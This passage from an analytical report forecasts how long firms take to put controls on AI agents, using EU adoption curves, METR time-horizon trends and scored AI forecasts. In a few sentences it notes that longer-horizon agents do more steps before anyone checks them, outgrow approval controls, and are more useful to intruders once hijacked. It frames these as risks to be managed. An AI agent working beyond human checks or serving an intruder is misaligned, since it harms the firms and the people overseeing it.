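| 2023 rate 8.0% | 35.2% |
| 2025 rate 21% | 58.5% |
| 2025 rate 22% | 166.5% |

The second and third rows use published variants of the rates. Cyprus Mail gives the unrounded 2025 rate, and EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises* gives 8.0% for 2023. These variants change the ceiling by less than two points. But a 2025 rate one point higher would have raised the ceiling by more than 20 points, and a rate above about 21.7% would have put it over 100%, which is impossible. Survey results often shift by a point for reasons unrelated to adoption.

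The cloud figures available in 2018 fail the test. Rates of 19%, 21% and 26% for 2014, 2016 and 2018 give a ceiling of 17%, which is below the 2014 rate. Growth sped up too much for any logistic curve to pass through all three points.

The 36.9% ceiling for AI adoption is probably too low. The curve that produces it passed its midpoint in late 2024 and predicts that 26% of EU firms will use AI in 2026, but the national figures already published for that year suggest 28 to 30%.

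The control gap also depends on the ceiling, but less than proportionally, because a lower ceiling goes with a steeper slope. With a lag of two and a half years, the peak gap for AI in the EU would be 16% of firms if the ceiling were 36.9% and 31% if it were 100%. McKinsey has asked about agents in only two years, and two data points cannot determine a slope, a midpoint and a ceiling, so any stated ceiling for agents is a guess.

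### Agents that improve during the lag

The model does not distinguish between a firm whose agent files expense claims and one whose agent can spend a week rebuilding the customer database. The difference matters because agents may improve a lot while a firm is still working on its controls.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR gives people and models the same tasks and fits a curve relating the models' success rates to task length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

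If the trend holds, a firm that adopts an agent today and gets it under control two years later, in late 2028, could by then have an agent with about 100 times the horizon (6.7 doublings), provided the supplier keeps updating the model. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). At that pace, it would be 11 times as long after two years.

Counting firms therefore understates exposure. In the simple model, a two-year lag creates twice as many uncontrolled firm-years as a one-year lag. If the harm an uncontrolled agent can do grows in proportion to its horizon, the two-year lag creates about 11 times as much exposure, because agents are much more capable in the second year. On this assumption, short lags are much more valuable, and slow adopters gain little safety from waiting because their first agent will be more capable.

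Harm probably does not grow in step with an agent's time horizon. An agent with a horizon of minutes can delete a folder in a second, and a better model may make fewer such mistakes. But a longer horizon lets an agent carry out more steps before anyone checks its work, and it makes a hijacked agent more useful to an intruder. It can also make an existing control obsolete. For example, a manager who approved ten short tasks a day in 2026 may be unable to judge one long task that touches thirty systems.

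### How much a time horizon can tell

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

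METR's data are weakest for the longest tasks. When it added more tasks lasting eight hours or longer in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high or too low, the error affects the newest models most and could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could also change if METR gave the hard tasks to stronger testers, a bias the reanalysis could not test.

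In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that a horizon describes the amount of human work a model can replace with a 50% chance of success, and that models usually finish much faster than people. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work alone for 27 hours or that a manager can safely hand over tasks of that length. Some tasks need a success rate above 98% before automating them makes sense. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a screen and clicking on it than for software tasks. Many office agents do this screen-based work.

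METR's longest tasks are self-contained, but most human projects that last months involve other people. A hundredfold increase on 27 hours would be about 16 months of full-time work, and METR warns in its note that reasoning about such horizons is speculative.

AI may also improve unusually easily in software and mathematics. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in those two fields, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by trial and error. AI has improved less at work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

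### Capability need not mean deployment

Results from inside AI companies suggest that agents do much less in daily use than on tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of how coding agents are speeding up its research. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. A success rate just under half puts the horizon for those research tasks at roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that gap is equal to a delay of about 11 months.

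The shortfall looks much larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the length that benchmarks suggest. Naam's benchmark estimate for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

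Naam's benchmark estimate is probably too high because it converts another index into METR's units. Benjamin Todd forecast a six-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and in October he still thought this was on track. OpenAI's internal figure is about one-thirtieth of six hours. The gap is still large, and Naam reasonably explains it by noting that benchmark designers need tasks with a clear right answer, while employees' requests are messier.

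Ordinary firms are further behind than AI laboratories because they have less money for agents and fewer people who know how to use them. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, while the median business paying for AI through Ramp spent $15.70 per employee per month. A firm that pays for an office assistant does not get the agents to which the horizons apply, even if both use the same model.

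The hundredfold increase is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much agents could change during a two-year lag in controls. The lower limit is hard to set because Naam's data cover only a few months. Suppliers can also close the gap between capability and use faster than firms expect by updating products that firms already have.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasts of AI capability in 2025 and 2026 mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but also underestimated progress. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to happen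 within six to 18 months.

Several AI forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but models reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected a three-hour 80% time horizon, which models reached in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

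Forecasts of AI use at work had smaller errors. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Most also correctly expected little change in employment and economic output. Adoption forecasts for agents should therefore lean toward the faster end of the range, but the evidence is too weak to justify going all the way there.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and forecasts in other samples look more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that asked for predictions of AI test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of everyday computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error, 20 points, was on Cybench, which tests hacking skill, the ability that matters most for attacks on poorly controlled agents.

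Forecasters can also be too quick to decide that a forecast was wrong. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. The tasks had changed since the forecast, but the forecast now looks good.

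Some forecasts have changed a lot on little evidence. In August 2026, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, a leading laboratory would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In November, the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, although METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

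People also give ranges that are too narrow. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. For one question, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right. The range of slopes used above, 0.3 to 0.9, may also be too narrow.

Forecasts about agents in business are harder to score. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gave 4 out of 10 to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's suggestion that agents might materially change companies' output in 2025. Some companies used agents that year, but the change in output did not happen at scale.

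The same article cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. That implies a slope of at least 2.5, five times the slope for AI adoption among American firms. Such a pace is conceivable because a supplier can add an agent to its product in one update. But the forecast counts products, and a product can include an agent that few customers switch on.

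If Gartner is right, far more firms have access to an agent than McKinsey's figures suggest. A firm using five randomly chosen business applications would have an agent in at least one of them 92% of the time, compared with 23% when 5% of applications had agents. Software updates could take such firms from no agents to several without the firms adopting anything, and their control lag would start on the day of the update.

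### What should change the forecast

The EU's adoption rate for 2026 will show whether the low ceiling is realistic. Eurostat published the 2025 rate on December 11, 2025, so the next one may be only days away. A rate of 26% would fit a ceiling of 37%. At 28%, the curve through the last three years would level off at about 67%, and at 30% it would have no ceiling, which would favour the steeper slopes for agents too.

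McKinsey's next survey will give better evidence about agents themselves. If the share of smaller organizations scaling agents is still about 22% in 2027, the slope for most firms is below 0.1, and the forecast that one firm in ten will have uncontrolled agents by 2028 is wrong. A rise to 30% would give a slope of 0.42 and support the forecast.

The most useful evidence on the lag would come from asking a random sample of firms the same question each year. In the British government's latest survey, 24% of businesses using or considering AI had practices for managing its risks, and another 38% planned to have them within a year. If about 60% have them in the next survey, the lag is around one year with a slope of 0.5. If only about 30% do, most of the plans have been delayed and the lag is closer to two and a half years. These practices cover AI in general, so the lag for enforced limits on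 agents is probably longer.

Data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that agents complete for employees could settle how much weight forecasts should give to agents' capability. If that length starts doubling every few months, as it does on METR's tests, counting the firms without controls will greatly understate the problem at firms whose controls lag by two years. If it keeps growing slowly, the count is a fair approximation of the problem.

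A change in suppliers' default settings would shorten the lag more than anything firms are likely to do themselves. Snowflake changed its login defaults only after the 2024 intrusions. The makers of office software may likewise wait for a serious incident involving agents at many ordinary firms, so the control gap could last until after the kind of harm that controls are meant to prevent.
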